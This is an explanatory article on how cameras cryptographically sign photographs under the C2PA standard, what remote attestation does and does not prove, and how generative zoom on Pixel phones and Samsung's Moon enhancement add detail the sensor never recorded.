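# When the trusted capture device itself generates what it signs

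## How a camera signs a photograph

A trusted capture device is a camera, phone or other recorder that attaches a cryptographic signature to what it records, so that others can check what kind of device produced the file and whether anyone has changed it. The idea is older than image generators. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, dates the first tools from the human rights group WITNESS and its partner, the Guardian Project, to about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. Cheap synthetic images have since turned signing from a niche request into a product feature. The Pixel 10's camera app signs every JPEG it takes, Sony and Nikon have built signing into cameras, and Apple announced it for the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026.

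Google, Sony and Nikon follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Provenance here means where a file came from and what happened to it afterwards.

### From light to a finished picture

When someone photographs a street protest with a phone, the lens focuses light onto the image sensor, a grid of millions of light-sensitive cells. The sensor converts the light at each cell into a number, called a raw value. A cell measures only brightness, so the maker covers the grid with a mosaic of tiny colour filters, and each cell then measures just red, green or blue light.

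The image signal processor (ISP), the part of the camera that turns raw readings into a viewable picture, takes over from there, usually with help from the camera app. It starts with demosaicing, which estimates the two missing colours at each point from what nearby cells measured. Noise reduction then smooths the random speckle of dim light. Phones also shoot several frames in quick succession, align them and average them. Averaging N frames reduces random noise by a factor of √N, so sixteen frames give about a quarter of the noise of one. Tone mapping then narrows the scene's brightness range, which is often far wider than a screen can show, so that the sky and shaded faces both stay visible. Compression comes last, and for a JPEG it discards fine variation that viewers rarely notice.

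About two thirds of the colour values in a demosaiced picture are therefore estimates, even before any AI model is used. Those estimates are based on measurements of the same scene, taken a few cells away. Generative processing adds plausible detail that the sensor did not record, based on a model's training on other pictures. The distinction is not sharp, because a neural network that removes noise also relies on training on other pictures to reconstruct a clean face or a brick wall.

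### From picture to signed file

Once the JPEG exists, the phone computes its hash, a short number of fixed length (256 bits with the common function SHA-256). Changing a single bit of the picture changes the hash completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can stand in for the picture.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The phone uses a private key to compute a signature over data that includes the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the private key is infeasible. A successful check therefore shows that something with access to that private key signed exactly that data.

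A public key is only a number, though, and a viewer cannot tell a phone maker's key from a forger's. An organisation called a certificate authority (CA) therefore signs and issues certificates, which tie a public key to a named product or company. Google runs its own CA for the Pixel 10. As Google's Lynch and Hanna explain in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (2025), each key and certificate is used for only one image, so nobody can use the key to link the protest photograph to another that the same person posted under a real name.

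A photograph may still matter years later, after the camera's certificate has expired. A trusted timestamp lets a viewer check that the camera signed the photograph while the certificate was still valid. To create one, a timestamping authority, a service with its own keys and clock, adds a second signature covering the camera's record and the date. The Pixel 10 can produce timestamps without a connection, using a clock isolated from the one its user can set.

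The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent security analysis of C2PA, exploited this to replace the timestamp on a signed image without invalidating the signature. Verification tools then displayed the altered date.

The scheme fails if someone copies the private key. Phones can keep the key in a secure element, a separate chip built to resist extraction, such as the Pixel's Titan M2. The software that prepares the protest photograph for signing can run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that runs code isolated from the rest of the phone, including its operating system. Both depend on a root of trust, the hardware or software that a scheme assumes is trustworthy and does not check. Here, that includes the phone's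 chips and the keys that the maker built into them.

Attestation is a statement, signed by a device's hardware, that identifies the device and the software it is running. Before Google's authority issues a certificate for the protest photograph, it uses attestation to check that the request comes from a genuine phone, that the phone booted an approved version of Android, that the requesting app is the registered one, and that the secure chip created the private key. It also checks how recent the phone's security patches are. Attestation can in principle identify a program, but that doesn't show that the program's output is trustworthy.

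*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), points out that most platforms can stop anyone from copying a key out of the chip that holds it but have very limited means of stopping an unauthorised program from using it there. The attacker may well be the camera's owner, who on a PC can usually replace any program, including the one that signs. Young and colleagues consider the problem "relatively tractable" on phones, because Android and iOS can detect an owner who has unlocked full control of the system and can shield an app from that owner. They are much more pessimistic about PCs, where most applications would need substantial redesign.

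### The C2PA manifest

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, prescribes the form of the signed record. The record's smallest unit is the assertion, a single statement about the file, such as the camera model or an edit. According to a question-and-answer paper from C2PA (2025), every record must contain at least two assertions. One lists actions such as "created" or "edited" and may include a digital source type, the field that distinguishes captured from generated content. The other, the hard binding, holds the hash of the picture.

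The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each. The camera signs the claim to produce the claim signature. The assertions, claim and claim signature together make up the manifest, which the camera embeds in the JPEG and which apps show to users as a Content Credential. The signature therefore covers the pixels through two layers of hashes. If someone alters a pixel, the picture no longer matches the hard binding. If they then correct the hard binding, that assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and correcting the claim invalidates the signature.

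A file cannot contain a hash of all its own bytes, so the hard binding skips the bytes that hold the manifest. The specification lets a camera skip other bytes too, partly so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the GPS location out of the hash. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a Pixel photograph, and a validator on C2PA's approved list displayed the false location without a warning. Few viewers will know which bytes the signature covers, although anyone relying on a signed photograph needs to know this.

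A validator is the software that checks a manifest for a viewer. It finds the most recent manifest in the file, looks for a valid timestamp, and traces the certificate to an authority on the C2PA Trust List, a register of accepted certificate authorities. It then checks the claim signature and compares the hashes. If the protest photograph passes, the viewer sees who signed it and what the assertions contain.

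*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that any re-encoding or recompression invalidates the hash, even when the picture looks the same. Social media platforms routinely re-encode uploads, so an honest file can fail validation. The specification also makes revocation checks optional, so a validator can pass a dishonest file without checking whether the issuer has withdrawn trust from its certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues found approved validators that accepted certificates whose keys were known to be compromised.

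C2PA and its critics largely agree on what a pass means when every check works as designed. According to Young and colleagues, the viewer can conclude that the file is unchanged since the signer made the manifest, but the assertions in the manifest "are not necessarily accurate". C2PA likewise says it does not judge whether provenance data is true. The viewer can therefore be no more confident in the protest photograph than in the device that signed it.

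### What an assurance level promises

C2PA uses its conformance programme to decide which devices deserve that confidence. The programme had a soft launch in June 2025, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. A manufacturer signs a legal agreement and submits a description of its product's security architecture. C2PA adds the products it accepts to a public list, and an authority on the Trust List may then issue certificates for them.

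The programme has two assurance levels. The certificate authority SSL.com explains in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* that Level 2 requires hardware-backed key storage and "dynamic" security evidence, while Level 1 is more flexible. Dynamic evidence, such as the Pixel's attestation, describes the state of a product when it requests a certificate. The authority writes the level into the certificate, and a particular phone may receive a lower level than its model's maximum. The Pixel 10 was the first device to reach Level 2.

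According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* page, a level expresses confidence that the claims a product signs "reflect its intended behavior". The intended behaviour is whatever the maker designed. Nothing in that definition would keep a camera app from Level 2 if it were designed to invent detail at high zoom and label the result accordingly. The level concerns hijacked software and stolen keys, and does not guarantee that a picture consists only of what the sensor measured.

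The levels may not deliver even the narrower promise. Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 0.1 of the programme and concluded that it certifies products largely on the applicant's word, without technical review or examination of source code. The Content Authenticity Initiative describes a process of diagrams, documentation and a round of questions from staff, which does little to rebut that conclusion. The criticism applies less to the attestation behind a Level 2 certificate on the Pixel, because Google's certificate authority checks hardware evidence from the phone itself. But that evidence only identifies the app as the registered one, and does not show what the app's code does to a picture. A viewer who accepts the result is therefore trusting Google as the maker of the phone, the app and Android, and as the operator of the certificate authority.

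### Where generated data can get in

Cameras usually sign near the end of the pipeline, after all the processing:

```
scene                    <-- a screen, a print or a staged scene
  |
lens and image sensor    <-- a false signal in place of the sensor's
  |
raw values
  |
ISP and camera app       <-- the maker's own generative processing
  |                      <-- a feature that accepts outside files
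finished JPEG            <-- a compromised operating system
  |
hash and manifest
  |
SIGNATURE
  |
signed file
```

Usually, the signer vouches for the output of a program, and that program may itself create content. Apple's design differs by using what the company describes as pixel-level signing at the time of capture.

C2PA's older specification for attestation relies on an assumption that is easy to overlook. One use it lists for a trusted camera app is to "implicitly prove that an image was obtained from the sensor". The proof is implicit because it assumes that the app is the authorised one and that the authorised app signs only what the sensor delivered. Hardware can check the first assumption, but the second is a belief about software design that can be false in several ways.

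A generative model that the maker built into the image signal processor or the camera app can fill in part of a picture without any attack, on a genuine phone with current software and a safe key. A viewer can learn of this only if the maker chose to record it in the manifest.

A camera feature that accepts outside files creates a vulnerability. Some cameras can blend a new exposure with a picture already on the memory card. If the camera signs the result as a fresh capture, anyone who can write to the card can get a valid signature on a picture from elsewhere without stealing a key. Golaszewski and colleagues cite a case in which Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6III to sign an AI image.

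An attacker who controls the operating system can replace the picture at some point between the raw values and the hash. The secure chip doesn't prevent this, because it receives only a few dozen bytes to sign and never the picture itself. Young and colleagues argue that a secure signing system has to account for the inputs to its protected component, including how they arrive. Lynch and Hanna concede that the security of any claim on the Pixel depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, which in turn depends on current security patches.

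Generated data can also enter the camera as light, or as a signal substituted for the sensor's, and every later stage may then work perfectly. C2PA's security document describes both. In its hardware example, an attacker injects data between the lens and the camera's processor, and the camera signs a fake. In its recapture example, someone photographs a picture on a high-definition television. The camera correctly records and signs what came through the lens, but the viewer draws the wrong conclusion. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a check that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. This addresses the television example, but a staged scene with real depth would still pass.

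## What attestation proves about a program and its output

In a simplified model of a camera, the lens and sensor turn a scene, w, into raw readings, s = g(w). A program turns the readings into a picture, y = f(s), and the device signs y. Attestation identifies the program by its measurement H(f), the cryptographic hash of its code.

When every check passes, the viewer knows that a key held in a genuine device, running software with measurement H(f), signed y. The viewer does not know how far the picture is from the readings, or how far the readings are from the scene. Let d be some measure of the difference between two images, with scene, readings and picture all converted to the same units of light. Then

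d(y, w) ≤ d(y, s) + d(s, w)

The viewer cares about the left-hand side, and attestation limits neither term on the right. The first term is the processing gap, which contains whatever the software changed or invented. The second is the sensing gap, which contains noise, blur and any false signal that reaches the sensor's output. (A photograph of a television falls outside both gaps, because the viewer is then wrong about w itself.)

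The processing gap can be as large as the programmer likes. Compare two programs:

```
ordinary(s):   return compress(tone_map(denoise(demosaic(s))))
invented(s):   return compress(generate("a street protest at dusk"))
```

The second program never reads s. If an attacker installs it on a phone whose maker approved only the first, the hash changes and attestation fails, as intended. If the maker ships the second program as its official camera app, the approved hash is the hash of `invented`. The phone then boots correctly, the secure chip protects the key, the measurement matches and the signature verifies. The manifest might still label the picture as generated, but the program that generated the picture also writes that label.

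If the picture depends on the scene only through the readings, then I(w; y) ≤ I(w; s) for every f, where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing therefore cannot make the picture more informative about the scene than the readings were, however sharp it looks. For `invented`, I(w; y) is zero.

### How a distant party checks a device

A hijacked phone could simply report the hash of an honest program. Remote attestation therefore never relies on a program's description of itself. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe the usual solution and give names to its parts. Their document, also known as RFC 9334, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. In a measured boot, each layer of software hashes the next one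 before starting it:

1. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. It signs the result or stores it where the bootloader cannot alter it.
2. The bootloader hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts it.
3. The kernel can do the same for an application, such as the camera app.
4. The device signs the collected measurements. The signed collection is the evidence.
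5. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, the measurements it considers acceptable, and issues a result.
6. The relying party, whoever has a decision to make, acts on the result.

To stop a phone from replaying old evidence, the verifier can send a fresh random number for the phone to include in what it signs.

The read-only code in the first step is a root of trust. No earlier layer measures it, so the verifier accepts it because an endorser, normally the manufacturer, vouches for it. An attacker who extracts the device's attestation key can forge evidence for any program.

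Android calls its version Key Attestation, and the protest photograph from the Pixel 10 fits the RATS roles like this:

| Role | Job | For the protest photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The phone |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware and the first layer of code | Google, as the phone's maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the acceptable measurements | Google, for Android and its camera app |
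| Verifier | Compares evidence with reference values | Google's certificate authority |
| Relying party | Decides what to believe | The viewer |

RATS permits this arrangement, since it allows one organisation to fill several roles. The arrangement follows what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model. The phone shows its evidence to Google, and the viewer later sees only Google's certificate, just as a border officer sees a traveller's passport but not the birth certificate used to obtain it. In the alternative, the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier. A newspaper that received H(f) this way could send it to a verifier of its choice.

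What attestation proves then depends on how a measurement gets onto the list of reference values, and no step involves comparing a picture with a scene. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that attestation shows a system to be in a good state only "for some value of 'good'". When they wrote, the working group's charter did not cover how providers should produce reference values, but one of the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* has since added detail.

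### What loaded and what ran

The phone measured f when f loaded, which may have been days before it took the picture, so the measurement doesn't fully support the viewer's conclusion that f was running at the time.

In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004), Sadeghi and Stüble give two conditions for a boot-time measurement to be useful. Nobody may overwrite the software after it is measured, and the party checking the hashes must be able to tell from them whether the system is trustworthy. They judged both conditions too strong for the operating systems of the time. An attacker could exploit a bug in a running program or alter part of its memory while it was temporarily stored on disk, and the hashed file would stay the same. Phones now isolate apps far better than PCs did in 2004, but a boot-time hash still cannot reveal a later takeover.

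The chip that stores the measurements doesn't monitor the program for changes either. On PCs this chip is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and Birkholz and colleagues note that a TPM does not collect measurements itself. Other components have to supply them. A hash also covers only the bytes that somebody chose to hash. If a camera app downloads a new image-enhancement model as a data file, f has changed in ways that affect the picture, but the measurement of the app's code may be the same as before.

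The input matters as much as the program. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) points out that a program's hash carries no information about the data the program is working on. Malware that replaces the readings s with a forged set s′ gets back f(s′), a signed picture made by an unmodified program. The paper also describes a bait and switch, in which one program passes attestation and a different one communicates afterwards. The defence is to tie a secret to the attested program, which in a camera means a signing key that only f can use. Young and colleagues found this protection very weak on PCs.

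### Attesting behaviour instead of a hash

Haldar and colleagues trace all these weaknesses to the fact that attestation identifies a file, while people want to know how a program behaves. This mismatch also creates a practical problem, because each version of a program has its own hash. If users can install any combination of n optional patches, there are 2ⁿ possible versions, so twenty patches give more than a million.

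One proposal is to run the program inside a trusted virtual machine, a layer of software that executes the program's instructions and can observe everything it does. A remote party sends the virtual machine a test, and the virtual machine runs it and signs the outcome. Two quite different programs can pass the same test.

Their prototype, a modified Java virtual machine, monitored a file-sharing program similar to Gnutella, in which computers share lists of the files they hold. Dishonest participants could flood a victim with traffic by falsely announcing that it had popular files. The monitor checked that each outgoing message carried a true network address and that any file the program offered was on the machine. Sending 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the monitor, so the checks added little time. But they were shallow, because a file with the right name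 can contain anything. Confirming that the file exists leaves the same kind of gap as confirming that a camera signed a picture.

Someone still has to certify the virtual machine. Haldar and colleagues attest it, its standard libraries and everything beneath it by ordinary hash. Their prototype had no trusted hardware, so its chain of certificates began at the operating system. The method reduces the software that people have to approve by hash, but someone also has to write a good test.

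That job is hard for the toy camera. A virtual machine that sees both s and y could calculate d(y, s) and refuse to sign if the difference is too large, which would catch `invented`. But noise reduction changes nearly every pixel a little, while altering one digit on a number plate changes a few dozen pixels a lot. A limit on the average difference could easily reject the noise reduction and pass the altered plate. Whoever writes the test has to decide which changes matter, and that depends on whether the photo is for a holidaymaker or a court.

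Sadeghi and Stüble worried that a content provider that can see exactly what software a customer runs can refuse to serve Linux users, and that an attacker who sees it can look up known security holes. They wanted a device to prove that it had some property P without revealing its configuration S₀. Their solution adds a trusted third party, which evaluates the configuration and signs a certificate that S₀ provides P. The TPM separately signs the configuration it measured, together with a fresh random number. The device then proves that both signatures are valid and refer to the same configuration, and that the property and the random number are the ones requested. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

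Here the third party certifies the properties, and the cryptography depends entirely on its judgement. Sadeghi and Stüble say that how it should evaluate properties is outside their scope, and they concede that determining what a configuration enforces is "difficult, if not impossible" in practice. A bug can also undermine a certificate after the third party has issued it. Sadeghi and Stüble note that short validity periods would help, but they find this unsatisfying.

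A testing laboratory could play this role for cameras by certifying that f adds no detail absent from the readings. The viewer would then get a meaningful statement instead of a 256-bit number. But the laboratory would have to decide where denoising ends and invention begins, which engineers have not agreed on. Keeping H(f) secret, which protects Linux users, would hurt the viewer here because nobody outside the laboratory could check its work.

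### Signing the readings

Another approach is to sign the sensor's readings. Saroiu and Wolman (2011) describe two designs for doing this on phones whose owners might have a reason to lie, for instance about where they were. The designs appear in *Trusted Sensors*, a Microsoft patent application that grew out of research they published in 2010. The first needs no hardware beyond a TPM. A small piece of trusted software, isolated in a virtual machine, reads the sensor and signs the result. The second builds the trusted computing functions into the sensor, so the readings are already signed when they leave it. In the toy camera, both designs sign s, but the second signs it before any software could substitute s′.

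In *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (2012), Liu, Saroiu, Wolman and a co-author built a system that signs sensor readings in software. They agree that signing in hardware is more secure, since far less software has to be free of bugs, but they chose software because sensors are a low-margin business and signing circuits add cost. On a PC, they modified the hypervisor, the layer that runs virtual machines, to send a GPS receiver's data straight to the isolated signing software. The port appeared empty to the ordinary operating system. The rerouting took fewer than 100 lines of code.

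Their most useful finding for cameras is that some GPS receivers have a simulated mode, which outputs made-up positions for testing. If uncompromised software reads a genuine receiver in that mode and signs the position with a secure key, the signature is valid but the location is false. So years before phones had image generators, a trusted device could already sign data it had generated itself.

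Liu and colleagues responded by making the signature cover the sensor's state as well as its reading. Their GPS record includes a quality field, and "simulation" is one of its possible values. They rejected letting apps request the state separately, because a single signature guarantees that the warning stays with the data. They also designed, but did not build, a camera version. Its signed record has fields for flash, focus, white balance, sharpness, exposure and several other settings, but none for invented detail, which no phone of the time produced. C2PA's digital source type now provides such a field, but like the GPS field, it relies on the component that generates the data to report that it did.

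Once s is signed, even an honest crop breaks the signature. Liu and colleagues suggest a second isolated program that checks the signature on the readings, edits them, and attests to its own code. A viewer could then trace the picture from signed readings through an identified f, which rules out a swapped input. This does not narrow the processing gap, which still depends on f. It also does not address the sensing gap, because Liu and colleagues exclude attacks on the physical surroundings, such as holding a lighter next to a temperature sensor.

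### When the program is public

When the vendor has published f, others can check what it does, so Haldar and colleagues are too harsh in writing that any assurance about behaviour drawn from a hash rests purely on trust in the vendor. Suppose engineers study the program once and establish that d(f(s), s) ≤ ε for every possible s, which they could not do for `invented`. The limit then holds for every photograph whose evidence contains H(f), provided that f ran unaltered on real readings. The finding does not carry over to different software, which would have a different hash.

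Publishing the list of approved hashes also constrains the maker. To put a special camera program on one journalist's phone, a company would need to get a second hash approved, and other people could see that hash and ask what it is for. Attestation on these terms is valuable, and Apple has partly met them by opening the processing software for its Reference Image feature to inspection. The `invented` example is an argument against approving programs that nobody independent has examined.

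Inspection reveals less when f contains a neural network, because the code can be the same whether the network removes noise or invents faces. What the network does depends on its weights, the millions of numbers set during training, and reading them doesn't reliably reveal what it will do to a particular blurred face. Testing the network on thousands of pictures can support a claim about its typical error, but it can't establish a limit on the error for every s.

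Even with ordinary code, people read the source code, but H(f) is the hash of the executable, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from that source. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how much an executable can do that its source code doesn't reveal. His argument has three parts.

A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, along with any extra material the author includes. A compiler can also contain information that its source code does not. Compilers are often written in the language they compile. The C compiler, for example, is a C program. To make it read `\v` as a vertical tab, a programmer first writes the character's code, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. After that, the source can define `\v` as `\v`. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but each new executable gets it from the one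 that compiled it.

Thompson altered the C compiler to recognise the Unix login program and add a secret password that would open any account. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed, so he added a second alteration that recognised the compiler itself and reinserted both alterations. He compiled this once, installed the result and restored the clean source. From then on, the compiler added the back door to the login program and both alterations to each new copy of itself, even though the source of both programs was clean. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The same trick could work in an assembler, a loader or processor microcode, where it would be even harder to find.

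According to *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, ACSAC 2005), Karger and Schell had already published the idea in 1974, and Thompson also used it to take over a real system whose owners never noticed. If the toy camera's compiler were compromised this way, engineers could read every line of f, find nothing wrong, compile it themselves, get exactly H(f), and still have approved a program that inserts generated pictures.

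### A second compiler

For two decades most people considered the attack impossible to counter. Wheeler's countermeasure, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler of different origin. Here A is the suspect compiler's executable, a is its source code, and T is the second compiler.

1. Compile a with T. The result, B₁, differs from A byte for byte, because T generates different machine instructions, but it should behave as the source code a prescribes.
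2. Compile a again, this time with B₁. Call the result B₂.
3. Compare B₂ with A.

If A is an accurate translation of a, then A and B₁ must produce identical output from the same input. A was made by compiling a with a compiler that behaves the same way, so B₂ and A should match in every bit. If A contains Thompson's alterations, B₂ lacks them and the two don't match.

The argument rests on five assumptions. T must not contain the same hidden alterations as A, although it can be slow, have unrelated bugs, or even contain malicious code that targets some other program. T must translate the source code a correctly, including any unusual language features it uses. Compilation must be deterministic, with no timestamps or random choices in the output. The account of how the vendor built A must be accurate. Finally, the computer that runs the test, including its operating system and comparison tool,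 must not have been tampered with to hide a difference.

Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, backed the method with a formal proof and listed demonstrations on a small C compiler, a Lisp compiler and the widely used GCC. On a security mailing list that year, Evron (2009) objected that distrust continues up and down the chain, past the compiler, until people take something on blind faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" can be redefined to include other components, so that the test covers them too. That answers part of the objection, since a tester can use a different operating system and processor for the second build, but at some point there is nothing independent left to compare with. The method still makes the attack harder, because the attacker must corrupt every compiler that a tester might pick instead of just one.

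### The equivalent for a camera

A direct way to check f, the phone's camera software, is to rebuild it. Independent engineers would check the compiler with Wheeler's method, use it to compile the published source code, and compare the hash of the result with the H(f) in the phone's evidence. They would need the source code for everything that processes the picture, including the image signal processor's firmware, as well as the weights of any neural network and a build process that produces the same bytes each time.

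A match between the builds would show that the executable corresponds to its source, but not that the source is harmless. If the source openly includes a step that generates detail, both builds will include it. Closing the processing gap requires comparing pictures. The camera could keep the signed readings s, and someone else could process them with f′, a plain pipeline from a different author. The two pictures would never match bit for bit, since no two makers choose the same colours or contrast. Once software has aligned the colours and contrast, a window or a digit that appears in y but not in f′(s) would stand out, though invented skin texture or foliage probably wouldn't.

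Storage is an obstacle. Uncompressed readings from a 12-megapixel sensor at 12 bits per cell take 18 megabytes, so a phone that merges sixteen frames would have to keep 288 megabytes for one photograph.

None of this addresses the sensing gap, because f and f′ both take the same s as input. A second camera, preferably with sensors from a different supplier, can check the first camera's sensing much as a second compiler checks the first compiler. Both cameras could still be photographing a television screen instead of a real event. But at a street protest, other people's phones often provide images for comparison, from angles that a forger did not choose.

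## Phone cameras that generate detail: Google's Pixel 10 zoom

In August 2025 Google released the Pixel 10 Pro and Pixel 10 Pro XL with a generative model in the camera app. The feature, Pro Res Zoom, extends zoom to 100x and uses the first diffusion model to run in the Pixel camera, according to Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*. Google shortened the name to Pro Zoom in March 2026 without changing how the feature works, according to TechRepublic's *Google Simplifies Pixel 10 Pro’s 100x Zoom Branding With New Name* (2026).

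The model is part of the approved camera app, so its pictures pass the same attestation checks as any others. In terms of the toy camera, the app falls between `ordinary` and `invented` because it reads s, then adds detail that s does not contain.

### How the zoom works

The Pro phones do not need the generative model for zoom up to 30x. Google's *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away* explains that the phone takes a burst of photographs while the user's hand moves slightly. The movement shifts each frame, so together the frames sample more points in the scene than one frame could. Software then aligns and merges them.

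Beyond 30x zoom, the phone still takes several frames, but a generative model then rebuilds the picture with what Google calls "new, detail-rich pixels". Engineers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to pictures and having the model predict the clean originals. The trained model can then turn pure noise into a picture, usually over many small steps. In a zoom feature, the blurred crop guides the model towards a picture with the same shapes and colours. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* describes a single-step model that runs entirely on the phone and adds details "the camera sensor couldn't physically capture on its own".

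The model runs after the user takes the photograph, and the phone saves the result beside the ordinary version. An early version of the model took about a minute per picture, and Google's engineers cut this to four or five seconds, according to Johnson (2025) in The Verge's *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera*.

Google does not apply the model to people. The technology site Android Authority showed the risk of doing so by running a diffusion upscaler (not Google's) eight times on one low-resolution portrait with identical settings. The eight resulting faces differed slightly, including in their eyes, eyebrows and hairlines. In a zoomed photograph of a street protest, the faces should get conventional processing, while the model can redraw placards, shop signs and number plates. This safeguard depends on the phone detecting people in a blurred crop.

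Google kept generative zoom in its 2026 Pro phones. Boone and Rathi's *The Pixel 11 series* (2026) announced zoom of up to 120x for the Pixel 11 Pro and Pro XL. Android Authority's *Thinking of buying the base Pixel 11?* (2026) notes that the basic Pixel 11 stops at 30x and has no generative zoom. PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) found that the model still enhances animals and objects but not people. The reviewer thought Samsung was pushing generative AI in the Galaxy S26 Ultra's camera app much harder than Google was in its own, but did not test Samsung's zoom.

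### What the sensor leaves open

The Pixel 11 Pro's telephoto camera has a 5x lens and a sensor with 48 million cells. A 120x picture uses 1/24 of the sensor's width and 1/24 of its height, or about 83,000 cells. If the phone saves the picture at its usual 12 megapixels, the picture has 144 pixels for every cell used, and the model has to fill in the rest.

Taking more frames does not help much, because the lens blurs fine detail before the light reaches the sensor. At this lens's aperture of f/2.8, a point of green light spreads into a disc about 3.8 micrometres wide, while the sensor's cells are only about 0.8 micrometres wide. A burst reduces noise and fills in the colour mosaic, but it can't recover the detail lost to that blur.

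Many different sharp pictures, x, would therefore have produced nearly the same readings. Bayes' rule describes how to weigh them:

p(x | s) ∝ p(s | x) · p(x)

The factor p(s | x) measures how well a candidate picture explains the readings, and p(x) measures how plausible the picture is in general. A model learns p(x) from its training pictures. This training has little influence when clear readings rule out most candidates, but it determines nearly all of the result when the readings are poor.

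Tests of the phones fit this account. Bhutani (2026), in *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous*, could read the lettering on a stone building from across a large park and make out the grooves around a carving on a 500-year-old step well. But the phone also drew a faint pattern on window panes that had none, and turned the text on a can in a dim room into gibberish. In Android Authority's test of a Pixel 10 Pro, a passenger jet photographed at 100x appeared with an engine detached from its wing.

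The window panes are the most worrying of these results because a patterned window would not make a viewer suspicious, whereas gibberish or a detached engine is obviously wrong. Bhutani found the error only by walking up to the door.

### Samsung's Moon

The same question came up about Samsung's Galaxy phones before phones signed their photographs. They took remarkably sharp pictures of the Moon at high zoom, and in March 2023 a Reddit user called ibreakphotos tested where the craters came from. The user shrank a picture of the Moon to 170 by 170 pixels, blurred it until the fine detail was gone, displayed it on a monitor in a dark room and photographed it from the other end of the room. The phone's picture contained detail that the picture on the monitor lacked. The user then displayed two blurred Moons side by side, and the phone sharpened only one, whereas a filter applied to the whole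 picture would have sharpened both.

Within days, Samsung explained that a feature called Scene Optimizer recognised the Moon, merged more than ten frames to reduce noise, and then applied a "detail enhancement engine" based on deep learning. Owners could switch the feature off. Samsung also said it was working to reduce confusion between the real Moon and pictures of the Moon. With that change, the Reddit test would no longer work, but the phone would still add the same detail to photographs of the real Moon.

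The Moon always shows nearly the same face to Earth, so craters that a model learned from other photographs are mostly in the right places. A Galaxy phone's picture might well have been closer to the real Moon than a blurry picture with no added detail. It would still have been poor evidence of how the Moon looked that night, because it could have left out a fresh crater. Generated detail is less reliable for a distant placard, because no training picture shows what is written on it.

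The method is worth keeping because it doesn't require access to Samsung's code. The tester only had to know in advance what detail the input lacked. Anyone can run the same test on a phone that labels its pictures as ordinary captures.

### What the labels mean

C2PA takes most of its labels for the origin of a picture from IPTC's *Digital Source Type*, a vocabulary from the International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets technical standards for news organisations. Four of its terms matter most here:

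| Digital source type | Definition, in brief | Use on the Pixel 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital capture | A digital camera or recorder captured it from real life | Google chose the next term for its photographs |
| Computational capture | A camera captured several frames from real life and merged them, using signal processing or "non-generative AI" | Ordinary photographs |
| Composite with trained algorithmic media | Someone augmented, corrected or enhanced it using a generative model | Photographs changed with generative tools |
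| Trained algorithmic media | An AI model trained on captured content created it | Fits wholly generated pictures, not photographs |

IPTC added the source type "computational capture" in September 2024 to cover the merging of exposures, which phones now do routinely. The Pixel 10 attaches a source type to every photograph it takes, and Bray (2025) told IPTC's photo metadata conference that this is "not optional".

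Viewers see simpler wording in Google Photos. For Android Authority's *It's surprisingly easy to remove Google's digital AI watermark* (2025), a reporter took pictures in several modes and checked how the app described them. It labelled an ordinary shot "Media captured with a camera" and, for a panorama, also noted that the phone had combined several images. It added "Edited with non-AI tools" to portraits, long exposures and pictures taken with Add Me, which combines two real shots to put the photographer into a group picture. Zoom pictures between 30x and 100x got "Edited with AI tools".

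That last label is accurate but broad. A photo from which someone has erased a bystander with Magic Eraser, Google's generative removal tool, gets the same wording as a zoomed-in photo of a deer. "Edited" also suggests that someone decided to change the picture afterwards, whereas the zoom model runs as part of taking it.

Google also shows who signed the information, such as "Info by Google LLC". If another company's app records an edit without indicating whether it used AI, Google Photos displays "May have been edited by AI tools." Since September 2026, people can see similar details in Google's messaging app. Sood found them by pressing on a picture and tapping "Info" (*Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, 2026).

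### Describing the change more precisely

C2PA manifests can record more than this. C2PA's July 2026 white paper, *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content*, covers an AI-disclosure assertion, which a signer attaches to a particular action in the manifest. The assertion must include the type of model and can also include the model's name, an identifier and the degree of human oversight. A zoom picture could therefore carry a record that a certain diffusion model enhanced it, which would at least distinguish it from a picture with a bystander removed.

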